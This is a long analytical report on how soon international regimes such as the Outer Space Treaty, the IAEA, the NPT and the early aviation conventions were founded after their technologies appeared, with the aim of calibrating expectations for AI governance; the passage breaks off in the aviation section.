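# How long after a technological breakthrough international regimes are founded, and what this suggests for AI

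## What is being timed, and how

An international regime is a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures by which states govern some matter together, such as air travel or nuclear power. People who wonder how soon states could agree on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often look at how long agreement took for earlier inventions, and three examples are cited repeatedly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) came 12 years after the atomic bomb (1945). The International Civil Aviation Organization came about four decades after powered flight (1903). Its treaty dates from 1944, and it began work under that name in 1947. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1993 and which took effect in 1997, came about eight decades after gas warfare (1915).

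The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most of its inspections now rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most of the world's states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five that had exploded one before 1967 promise not to help others get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for flights between countries, from pilots' licences to radio procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from making, holding or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. A permanent body in The Hague inspects the members.

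The arithmetic in all three figures is sound, but they measure different kinds of interval. The nuclear figure runs from the first explosion to a working agency. The aviation figure starts at a first demonstration, when hardly any government had a use for the machine. The chemical figure starts at the first large-scale use in war, long after chemists knew the substance. Carl Wilhelm Scheele made chlorine in 1774, so counting from discovery would give 219 years to the signing in 1993. Comparing the 12 years with the 80 can't reliably show that diplomats worked faster on the bomb unless both intervals start and end at the same kinds of event.

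### Regimes, treaties and organisations

The usual definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). A regime, in his definition, is the set of implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in some area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific commands and bans, and decision-making procedures are the ways states make collective decisions.

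The law of outer space has all four. Its principle is that space exploration should benefit every country. One of its norms is that no state may claim the Moon as territory, and one of its rules is that no state may put nuclear weapons into orbit. Its procedure is for a United Nations committee to decide by consensus.

A treaty is a text that binds the states that ratify it, and an organisation is a body with members, staff and a budget. A regime can have both or neither. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which a group of states has limited its exports of missile parts since 1987, has no treaty and no permanent secretariat. Krasner counts the protection of foreign envoys as a regime, and that protection rested on custom for centuries before states wrote it into a convention in 1961.

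Some arrangements don't count as regimes. Krasner follows Robert Keohane, another scholar of regimes, in distinguishing a one-off agreement from a regime, which makes further agreements easier. He also cites Robert Jervis, who would not call the limits both sides observed in the Korean War a regime. Each side avoided bombing the other's sanctuaries, for example, but they observed such limits out of short-term interest and would have dropped them when that interest changed.

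This definition makes regimes hard to date, because expectations converge gradually. The date has to come from a written act, such as a resolution, signature or ratification, and will sometimes be later than the regime's real beginning. A written act can also make a regime look more effective than it is. Susan Strange, the sharpest critic in the volume that Krasner edited, held that these arrangements collapse easily once bargaining power or national interests shift among the states that negotiated them. If she was right, a regime's founding date is little evidence of whether it ever restrained anybody. A regime founded soon after a breakthrough did not necessarily succeed.

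### The stages of a treaty

A treaty is made in steps, each with its own date. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main text of space law, is a clear example because it went through them so quickly.

A treaty starts as a proposed text. For the Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft to the United Nations on June 16, 1966. Negotiators then settle the final wording and the text is adopted, in this case by the General Assembly on December 19, 1966. Governments sign next, and they began signing this treaty on January 27, 1967, in Washington, London and Moscow. A state that signs shows that it intends to join and must not undermine the treaty in the meantime, but it is not bound by the terms until it ratifies, usually with its parliament's consent. The US Senate consented on April 25, 1967. A treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it.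 The Outer Space Treaty needed five, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and it had them on October 10, 1967.

One treaty went from first drafts to binding law in less than 16 months. The Chemical Weapons Convention took over four years just to get from signature to entry into force. If a treaty also creates an organisation, there is a further stage, because staff must be hired, offices opened and inspectors trained before the organisation does any work.

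The clock can therefore start at several points. The plausible starting events are these:

- a discovery, when somebody works out the principle (Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his analysis of rocket travel into space in 1903);
- a first demonstration, when somebody shows that the thing works;
- a first use for the purpose that worries or interests states, whether in war or in trade;
- wide use, when many states or firms have the technology, which is the hardest to date because it has no single day.

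The end events run roughly from easy to hard:

- a first resolution or committee;
- a declaration of principles that binds nobody in law;
- a signed treaty;
- its entry into force;
- a working body;
- an inspectorate that can go and check whether states comply.

Proposals do not belong on the second list, because anyone can make one at any time. In January 1957, nine months before the first satellite reached orbit, the United States proposed to the United Nations that states send objects into space only for peaceful and scientific purposes, but no state had agreed to anything by then.

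The founding lag is the date of the end event minus the date of the starting event:

founding lag = end date − start date

A founding lag is negative if the rule came before the technology. With four kinds of start and six kinds of end, one technology can have up to 24 founding lags. Each answers a different question, so a lag is nearly useless without its start and end dates.

### Spaceflight, worked through

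The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on October 4, 1957. The UN General Assembly set up its first committee on the peaceful uses of outer space on December 13, 1958, a founding lag of 1.2 years. The Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for space on December 13, 1963, a lag of 6.2 years. States signed the Outer Space Treaty on January 27, 1967, after 9.3 years, and it entered into force on October 10, 1967, ten years and six days after Sputnik.

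The shortest of these numbers makes the United Nations look faster than it was, because the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused to take part in the committee of 1958, whose membership they thought was stacked against them. The Assembly replaced it in December 1959 with a permanent committee, which first met on November 27, 1961. Both space powers therefore first sat together in the committee 4.1 years after Sputnik. On the other hand, Sputnik passed over dozens of countries in its first days and no government formally protested. One could argue that the regime's most basic norm, that satellites may fly over foreign territory, arrived within weeks and without any text, so a count of written acts misses it.

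Moving the start date changes the lags much more. The V-2, the German ballistic missile of the Second World War, first flew successfully on October 3, 1942. In June 1944, a test rocket rose well above 100 kilometres, the height many people treat as the edge of space, so there is a fair case that spaceflight began with the V-2. German forces first fired it at cities on September 8, 1944. The table gives the founding lags in years.

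| Clock starts at | First UN committee (December 13, 1958) | Declaration of principles (December 13, 1963) | Treaty signed (January 27, 1967) | Treaty in force (October 10, 1967) | Inspectorate (none by December 5, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First successful V-2 flight (October 3, 1942) | 16.2 | 21.2 | 24.3 | 25.0 | more than 84 |
| First V-2 attack (September 8, 1944) | 14.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 23.1 | more than 82 |
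| Sputnik (October 4, 1957) | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 | more than 69 |

Excluding the last column, the interval ranges from 1.2 to 25 years, a factor of about 21, for the same technology and the same diplomats. Someone could therefore use accurate figures to argue that states move quickly, by choosing the bottom left cell, or slowly, by starting in 1942.

The starting event should be the arrival of the thing the regime governs. The Outer Space Treaty governs what states do in orbit and on celestial bodies, and no state could do anything in either place in 1944, when the V-2 was first used. Sputnik is therefore a better start for that treaty. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target, and those missiles are the V-2's descendants. If the V-2 starts the clock, a better end point is the Missile Technology Control Regime of April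 1987, which came 42 years and seven months after the first V-2 attack. This rule won't settle every case, since people disagree about what a regime is for, but it rules out some of the less sensible pairings.

On November 14, 1957, 41 days after Sputnik, the General Assembly asked for a joint study of an inspection system to ensure that objects sent through space served only peaceful and scientific purposes. Nobody built one. The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon, on notice and on a basis of reciprocity, but it provides no inspection of satellites or of what they carry. If the end event is the founding of an inspectorate, spaceflight is an unfinished case, and we know only that its lag exceeds the time elapsed so far. Averaging the lags of only the regimes that states did found gives a figure that is too short, because it leaves out the technologies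 that still have no regime.

Existing regimes can also be slow to change. The revision lag is the time from a new development or failure to the date on which an existing regime changes its rules in response. On January 24, 1978, the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 fell from orbit and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor over northern Canada. The UN General Assembly adopted principles for the use of nuclear power sources in space on December 14, 1992, a revision lag of 14.9 years. That is about five years longer than the time from Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty's entry into force, even though the principles are not legally binding. One case proves little, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that states adapt existing regimes quickly.

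Krasner's account helps distinguish revising a regime from founding one. New rules or procedures are a change within a regime as long as its principles and norms stay the same, but new principles or norms create a new regime. He also shows how people can disagree about which has happened. When the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, began to allow special treatment for poor countries, rich countries called this a temporary exception to the old norms, while speakers for the Third World saw the start of an order based on redistribution. The Chemical Weapons Convention raises the same problem, since states had already banned the use of poison gas in 1925. The convention has a founding lag of about eight decades if it counts as a new regime, but belongs in a different column if it counts as a revision.

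### Institutions that trail machines

Timing these gaps assumes that technology changes first and institutions follow late. The American sociologist William F. Ogburn set out this idea in *Social Change* in 1922 and gave it its best-known name, "cultural lag". He separated the material side of a culture, such as its factories and tools, from the customs, laws and forms of government by which people adjust to it. He argued that the material side usually changes first, causing a period of maladjustment until the rest catches up. In the Society for the History of Technology's obituary essay *William Fielding Ogburn*, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan explained that Ogburn traced most of what people call social problems to such delays, and expected new delays to begin as old ones ended.

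Ogburn's main test was the law on industrial accidents in the United States. He estimated that machine industry had made accidents a serious problem by 1850 to 1870, and that American states had compensation laws for injured workers by about 1915, a lag of about half a century. Ignorance did not explain the delay, since Germany had a scheme in 1884. Like a founding lag, Ogburn's lag is the time between two points, but his starting point was when a new arrangement had become desirable, which is a judgement about what people ought to have done. He conceded that both points were hard to place. For the conservation of American forests, he had to ask when the country should have begun it, and settled on some time in the decades after 1850.

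Writers on world affairs had used the argument before Ogburn's book. Zaidi (2021), in *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, finds it in Norman Angell in 1913 and, from the 1920s, in almost every British and American liberal internationalist, meaning those who hoped that trade, law and bodies like the League of Nations would replace war. They argued that science had tied the world together and made weapons far deadlier, while governments still behaved as separate and jealous nations. In 1934 the historian James T. Shotwell called for a scientific study of international relations, arguing that science was forcing "a complete readjustment of the activities of mankind". Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* records that Shotwell later took part in the debates over an international air force and then over control of atomic energy.

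Sociologists applied the argument to the aeroplane and the bomb in the most detail. Ogburn's 1946 study of aviation, paid for by United Airlines, forecast that flying would strengthen regional groups of states and eventually lead to cooperation in world government. For the bomb, he recommended international control and moving people out of America's largest cities. Hornell Hart of Duke University blamed the atomic crisis on social science having fallen behind physics. He was encouraged that society had already closed other lags, citing falling deaths from typhoid and air crashes. Zaidi regards Hart's work as the last attempt to make the argument in international relations. Scholars in the early Cold War cared more about power, and Hans Morgenthau, the most influential of them, denied that a world united by technology would unite politically.

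The argument came back under a new name, the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Andrew Askland's introduction gives the example of privacy law. Legislators draft a rule for current information technology, and by the time the rule applies, its wording no longer covers the technology. In the foreword, the philosopher Peter French warned that the lag would grow exponentially if people let it. The publisher's summary adds that oversight has become slower. These last two claims describe trends, so one can check them against dates, unlike the general complaint that law lags behind technology.

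Critics have long objected that "lag" assumes a correct adjustment that everyone can recognise. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* notes that parts of a culture may change at different speeds and fit together badly without any of them being behind. The internationalists illustrate the problem, since they agreed that politics trailed science but each proposed the solution he already favoured. The lawyer Raymond Fosdick wanted the League of Nations. H. G. Wells, in a best-selling 1933 novel, put a small group of aviators in charge of the world. The publisher Emery Reves in 1945 rejected all leagues of sovereign states and demanded a world federation. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on Ogburn, attributes the long life of his concept to this kind of use, which let social scientists take sides while appearing only to measure. Ogburn himself saw part of the difficulty,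 noting that the present arrangement begins to look late whenever somebody thinks of a better one.

Measuring only the time between two dates avoids most of that. The Outer Space Treaty came 10.0 years after Sputnik, whether a reader thinks the treaty excellent, toothless or unnecessary. Calculating that interval requires no judgement about when states should have acted.

The measured delay still depends on which events are chosen. Ending the count at the creation of an inspectorate assumes that an adequate regime needs one, and by that standard the governance of space has failed for 69 years. If the count ends at the first committee, the United Nations looks fairly quick. The only remedy is to state both the start and end dates and, where the choice matters, to give more than one pair.

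Drezner (2019) argues in *Technological change and international relations* that technological change and world politics affect each other. Sputnik, for example, was partly a product of the same rivalry that governments later tried to contain by treaty. Both superpowers had announced in the summer of 1955 that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific programme, and the rocket that carried Sputnik was a missile built for the Cold War. The time between the launch and the treaty therefore doesn't cleanly measure how fast governments respond to a shock from outside.

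A count of years also doesn't measure how much the technology changed during negotiations. A technology that doubles in power every few months changes more in ten years than rocketry did. To account for this, the report also uses a relative lag, which is the founding lag divided by the technology's doubling time.

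## From the atomic bomb to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 12-year figure for nuclear energy runs from the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, to July 29, 1957, when the IAEA's statute entered into force. But states had set up an international body for atomic energy less than six months after Hiroshima, and the IAEA had no right to inspect West Germany's nuclear industry until 1977. The table lists the main steps. "Safeguards" are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and "comprehensive" safeguards cover all such material in a country.

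| Step | Date | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission created | January 24, 1946 | 0.5 |
| IAEA Statute approved | October 23, 1956 | 11.2 |
| IAEA Statute in force | July 29, 1957 | 12.0 |
| First general IAEA safeguards rules | January 31, 1961 | 15.5 |
| Irish resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons | December 4, 1961 | 16.3 |
| Moscow–Washington hotline agreed | June 20, 1963 | 17.9 |
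| NPT opened for signature | July 1, 1968 | 22.9 |
| NPT in force | March 5, 1970 | 24.6 |
| Committee completes the model for comprehensive safeguards under the NPT | March 10, 1971 | 25.6 |
| First agreement on that model in force (Finland) | February 9, 1972 | 26.5 |
| Agreement in force for West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries | February 21, 1977 | 31.5 |

Hiroshima is a sensible starting point, because hardly any government knew of the bomb before then. The underlying science was public earlier. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938 and published the result on January 6, 1939. By that May, a team in France had taken out patents on nuclear power and nuclear explosives. Counting from the German publication would add 6.6 years to every figure in the table, while counting from the first test explosion, Trinity, on July 16, 1945, would add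 three weeks.

States signed the UN Charter in San Francisco twenty days before the Trinity test. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, David Fischer calls it the last great treaty whose negotiators, except perhaps for a few, knew nothing of the nuclear threat. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and wrote the book for the agency's fortieth anniversary in 1997, so he has first-hand knowledge and is sympathetic to the agency.

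### A commission within six months

Some of the people who knew about the bomb wanted talks before anybody used it. In July 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, but Winston Churchill sharply rejected the idea. In June 1945 a group of physicists on the project, led by James Franck, asked for an international agreement to prevent the bomb's use. On September 12, 1945, after Hiroshima, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised President Truman to approach Moscow directly. He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet distrust. Truman did not take the advice. None of these proposals counts as an end event, but the first two came before Hiroshima, so the later delay did not occur because governments needed years to think of international control.

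The United States approached its allies first. On November 15, 1945, 101 days after Hiroshima, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada offered to share scientific literature with any country that would do the same, once enforceable safeguards existed against military use. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) treats this declaration as the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards. In Moscow on December 27, the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, on condition that the commission came under the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, on January 24, 1946.

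That is a founding lag of 171 days. It was so short largely because the resolution imposed no obligations. The commission could study the problem and make proposals, but it had no power over reactors or uranium.

The United States already had a committee working on what to propose, under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its technical consultants, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, did most of the thinking. The committee's report of March 1946 began from the view that inspection alone would fail if each country went on running its own nuclear industry. An international Atomic Development Authority should therefore own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help to make a bomb. States would keep only safer activities, such as running power stations on fuel that the authority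 had "denatured" so that nobody could use it in weapons. (The consultants thought this was possible, but it isn't.)

The authority would also spread its plants across different countries, so that no state would get all of them if the arrangement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its own plants and bombs in stages after the authority was established.

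Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies; the authority would own or manage only what was dangerous to world security. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, with no state able to veto it. A survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, would take place early on. He presented his version to the commission on June 14, 1946, just over ten months after Hiroshima.

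Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal that reversed the order of the steps. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. They would work out controls only afterwards, and the veto would apply throughout. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, so it alone would have had to destroy any.

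On December 30, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American proposal, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the matter would next go to the Security Council, the abstentions amounted to a veto. The commission kept meeting, about 200 times in all, before it gave up.

### Could the Baruch Plan have closed the gap?

One could argue that the world came close to founding a stronger regime than the IAEA in 1946. A radical plan was proposed within a year of the bomb, and ten governments backed it while only two held out. If that is right, the 12 years it took to found the IAEA were mostly due to one bad negotiation, and a better negotiator than Baruch might have succeeded.

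The Soviets objected to the plan's substance as well as to Baruch's manner. The Americans would learn where Soviet uranium and laboratories were before giving up anything comparable, and they could then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint. He said Moscow could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its ore, and Baruch was asking it to reveal both before he decided whether to continue. Inspections could also show American bombers where to strike. *Pravda* asked why the United States would go on making bombs during most of the transition. And since America and its allies dominated the UN, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

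Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Two of those causes would have troubled any plan. Because only one side had the bomb, any order of steps would have favoured somebody. Soviet leaders also believed that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington that they had no secret bomb would expose their country to attack.

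Support was also weak on both sides. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army in Europe was shrinking, and they expected to stay ahead for years. At the end of July 1946, with Baruch's talks barely under way, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing nuclear know-how for industry until effective safeguards existed. Stalin had put the head of his secret police in charge of a bomb programme on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was an interested party writing in hindsight, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the programme's early start supports his claim.

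The veto took up much of the argument but probably mattered least. Critics, including Acheson, pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules said. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to concede it. Even if a more flexible negotiator had dropped the point, there might still have been no treaty.

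Zaidi and Dafoe list some unlikely circumstances in which control might have succeeded, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and leaving more accommodating successors, or the two powers having equal forces and fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia. They also stress that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. Calling the failure "overdetermined" is therefore a judgement about likelihood that nobody can prove.

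Timing is a separate reason for doubt. Even if all twelve members had voted yes, they would only have approved a report. Somebody would still have had to draft a treaty, get it through the US Senate and build an authority able to run dangerous plants around the world. The IAEA, a far weaker body, took 3.6 years from the speech that proposed it to entry into force. Counted from Baruch's speech, the same interval ends in February 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. States could move faster in the 1940s. The UN Charter took just over a year from the draft of October 1944 to entry into force in October 1945, and at that pace a Baruch treaty would have come into force in the summer of 1947. That is about the best case. The founding lag would have been nearly two years, and the United States would still have had its bombs when the treaty took effect.

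A more modest Soviet proposal, made on June 11, 1947, is perhaps the better candidate for a missed chance. States would have reported on their nuclear programmes and admitted international inspectors. Fischer finds the scheme similar to the one that states accepted under the NPT two decades later, but the United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. One large difference was that inspectors would also have gone into the United States and the Soviet Union, which the NPT exempted. This exemption is probably part of why the NPT succeeded, since the governments drafting it were asking other countries to accept most of the inspection.

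### Atoms for Peace and the agency of 1957

For the next few years American policy was to keep the secret of the bomb and buy up uranium ore. The United States, Britain and Canada formed an agency that for a time bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that American intelligence analysts in 1949 considered mid-1953 the most likely date and 1950 the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, 4.1 years after Hiroshima. Britain followed in October 1952.

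These tests made secrecy much less useful. By 1953 American companies were also beginning to worry about losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. Stalin died that March, and the new American president, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted a way out of the deadlock. On December 8, 1953, he proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other bomb material to a common bank. An international agency would guard the material and lend it out for power stations, medicine and farming. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. If the contributions were large enough, neither side would have the material for a decisive attack. Eisenhower recommended the idea partly because it could begin without a worldwide system of inspection, the issue that had stalled Baruch's talks.

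Moscow's first reply was dismissive. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov objected that power reactors all over the world would produce material that could be used in bombs. He was right, and an American official had to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets later asked how the United States meant to prevent this, the Americans had no better answer than that "ways could be found".

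The United States began drafting the IAEA's statute without the Soviet Union, at first with a small group of allies and uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the drafting on July 18, 1955. A group of twelve countries wrote most of the statute in eight weeks in early 1956. A conference of 82 states approved it on October 23, and nine months later it had enough ratifications to take effect. India objected most to inspection. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, complained that a board of "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would come to dominate the countries it helped.

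For the first 8.3 of the 12.0 years, nobody in power had proposed the IAEA. Negotiation and ratification took the other 3.6 years, and the Soviet Union stayed out of the talks for 19 months of that time. Once the main governments were all taking part, they needed only two years to finish.

The count could also start with civil nuclear energy, since that is much of what the statute governs. The first reactor to supply a public electricity grid, the Soviet station at Obninsk, began doing so on June 27, 1954. That was 3.1 years before the statute entered into force and more than six months after Eisenhower made his proposal. On this count the IAEA is one of the fastest regimes in the report. Both counts are defensible, because the agency was set up both to promote nuclear energy and to inspect its use. But 12 years is not the time it took to control the bomb, because the agency had no control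 over any country's weapons.

When the IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957, it could not send inspectors into a country at will to check for cheating. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have that power in mind. A state that joined took on one legal duty, to pay its share of the budget. It had to accept safeguards only if it asked for them, or on projects for which it had sought the agency's help. A country could build everything itself, or buy it directly from the United States, and never see an IAEA inspector. Most buyers preferred to deal directly, and by the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

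The plan for a bank of nuclear material also failed. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, while the American arsenal alone grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower intended four main tasks for the agency, and that none was likely to be achieved soon when it began work.

The IAEA's inspectorate barely existed at first. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency not set up a safeguards division for the time being, but the board of governors rejected this by 17 votes to 6. That November the United States signed an agreement that left nuclear inspections in six Western European countries to EURATOM, their own atomic energy organisation. The American governor at the IAEA had warned that, without a compromise, "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished",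 but the US government gave priority to tying West Germany into Western Europe. The agreement also gave the Soviet Union less reason to support the agency, because Soviet officials would have no view of the nuclear industry they feared most.

The board did not approve general rules for safeguards until January 31, 1961, and these covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, which were mostly research reactors. An inspector had to give at least a week's notice and follow a route set by the host government, which could also reject the inspector altogether. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway that produced almost no power. If the regime's founding is dated to when it first had a working inspectorate, even a very small one, it came about 17 years after Hiroshima.

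### The hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. On June 20, 1963, the two countries signed an agreement in Geneva to connect Moscow and Washington with a direct teleprinter line, which became known as the hotline. That was 17.9 years after Hiroshima, but less than eight months after the crisis ended. It might be fairer to measure the lag from August 21, 1957, when the Soviet Union first successfully flew a missile able to reach another continent and warning times began to shrink to minutes. The lag is then 5.8 years.

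The hotline was a much smaller step than the Baruch Plan. It involved only two states, needed no parliament's approval, and required neither side to reveal or surrender anything. Both governments committed only to keeping a line open, which suited them whatever they thought of each other. A treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground followed on August 5, 1963, one day short of 18 years after Hiroshima.

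In the same month as the hotline agreement, the Soviet governor surprised the IAEA's board by voting to extend safeguards to reactors of any size. Fischer has no doubt that the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme, though he also considers, among other reasons, the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb. The Soviet shift moved the agency more than the previous six years of debate had. The number of nuclear plants covered by its agreements rose from 36 in 1964 to 82 in 1970.

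By then both superpowers were worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China did so in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Ireland had been pressing for a treaty against their spread since October 1958, and on December 4, 1961, the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution without opposition. It called on states with nuclear weapons to promise not to pass them on and on other states to promise not to acquire them, and the NPT was later based on these two promises.

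Getting from the resolution to the treaty took another 6.6 years. Serious talks began in Geneva only in 1965. The main obstacle was an American plan for NATO allies, including West Germany, to share in running a nuclear-armed fleet, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving Germans the bomb. After the United States let that plan lapse, the two powers agreed on a text. States began signing the NPT on July 1, 1968, and it took effect on March 5, 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it.

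Before the treaty, states had no duty to let the IAEA inspect them. The treaty required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including anything it had built itself. The agency could take on this work partly because of a clause Thailand had added to its statute in 1956, which let a state ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities, though the more cynical delegates had thought no sensible government would ask.

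In June 1970 a committee open to all the agency's members met to write the standard agreement, and 48 states took part. It finished on March 10, 1971, and Finland's agreement, the first under the NPT, took effect on February 9, 1972. Mexico had accepted similar coverage in September 1968 under a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. This made it the first country outside Western Europe with its whole nuclear industry under international inspection, after a lag of 23.1 years.

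West Germany and Japan, the countries that worried people most, came last. They would not ratify the NPT until they had settled what inspectors could do on their territory. The inspection agreement with the EURATOM countries, including West Germany, took effect on February 21, 1977, and the one with Japan on December 2, 1977, 32.3 years after Hiroshima. In return for joining, the industrial states got limits on routine inspections. Inspectors would check nuclear material that a government had declared, and would normally go only to previously agreed points in each plant.

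Many other states stayed outside at first, including France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, compares the early NPT to a white picket fence because it marked a boundary but did little to stop anyone crossing it. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and exporting countries responded by tightening their rules on nuclear sales. Robichaud estimates that the world took three decades to build a stronger regime with nearly universal membership. Nuclear governance was completed at least a decade after the IAEA was founded in 1957, and several decades after if completion requires an agency that could catch a determined cheat.

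### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. After its defeat in the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal and give up its nuclear weapons programme. That June, inspectors were refused entry to a site and watched Iraqis drive away lorries loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. By the end of October they had found that Iraq was working on three methods of enrichment and on the design of a bomb. The programme had apparently begun in 1981. In an industrial country it would have cost more than ten billion dollars.

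The IAEA's routine inspections had worked as the committee of 1970–71 intended. Inspectors had checked the material that Iraq declared and accounted for all of it. The secret programme used other material at other sites, which routine inspections did not cover. The standard agreement allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but the agency had never used them at an undeclared site, and it had no intelligence service to tell it where to look.

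The agency's board found Iraq in violation of its agreement on July 18, 1991. It approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement giving inspectors more information and wider access, on May 15, 1997, a revision lag of 5.8 years. Some changes came much sooner. By the end of 1992, the board had confirmed that inspectors could demand to visit undeclared sites and had agreed that the agency could use intelligence from governments. When the agency demanded such a visit in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

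The rest of the reform was split into two parts, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In June 1995, 3.9 years after its finding against Iraq, the board approved the measures that the agency could take under its existing legal powers. The other measures required new powers, which governments had to negotiate. About 70 states took part, according to the IAEA. Their committee worked from the summer of 1996 to April 1997, so drafting the final text took less than one of the 5.8 years.

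The lag between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 and the Additional Protocol of 1997 is about six years, but it is roughly 16 years if counted from 1981, when the programme began. Iraq had exploited the weakness in the rules for about ten years before anyone found it. Counting from 1991 is right only for measuring how fast states react to what they know, so a measure of how long the rules were inadequate should start in 1981.

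The board's approval also didn't bind any country, because each state decides whether to accept the protocol. In 2023, 26 years after the vote, Robichaud wrote in Asterisk that it was in force in 140 states.

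## From powered flight to ICAO

The figure of about four decades for aviation is the 41.0 years between the Wright brothers' first powered flight, on December 17, 1903, and the signing of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, on December 7, 1944. But states had already signed a treaty on international flight, the Paris Convention, on October 13, 1919, 15.8 years after the Wrights' flight. By 1944, a permanent commission had been writing technical rules under that treaty for 22 years.

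### The conference of 1910

Balloon flights across borders first prompted diplomats to meet. In 1908, at least ten German balloons crossed into France carrying more than 25 people, most of them German officers. On July 25, 1909, Louis Blériot flew an aeroplane across the English Channel and landed near Dover without permission or identity papers. France wanted to avoid an ugly incident, so it invited the other European powers to Paris. Nineteen states began talks there on May 18, 1910, 6.4 years after the Wrights' first powered flight. ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910* explains that France invited nobody from other continents because their aircraft seemed unlikely ever to reach Europe.

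By the end of June the delegates had a draft of 55 articles and three annexes, covering the registration of aircraft, pilots' certificates, customs and rules of the air. They then broke off so governments could study the draft. When they met again on November 29, the British ambassador moved to adjourn indefinitely (The Spectator, *The Laws of the Air*, 1910), and the conference never met again.

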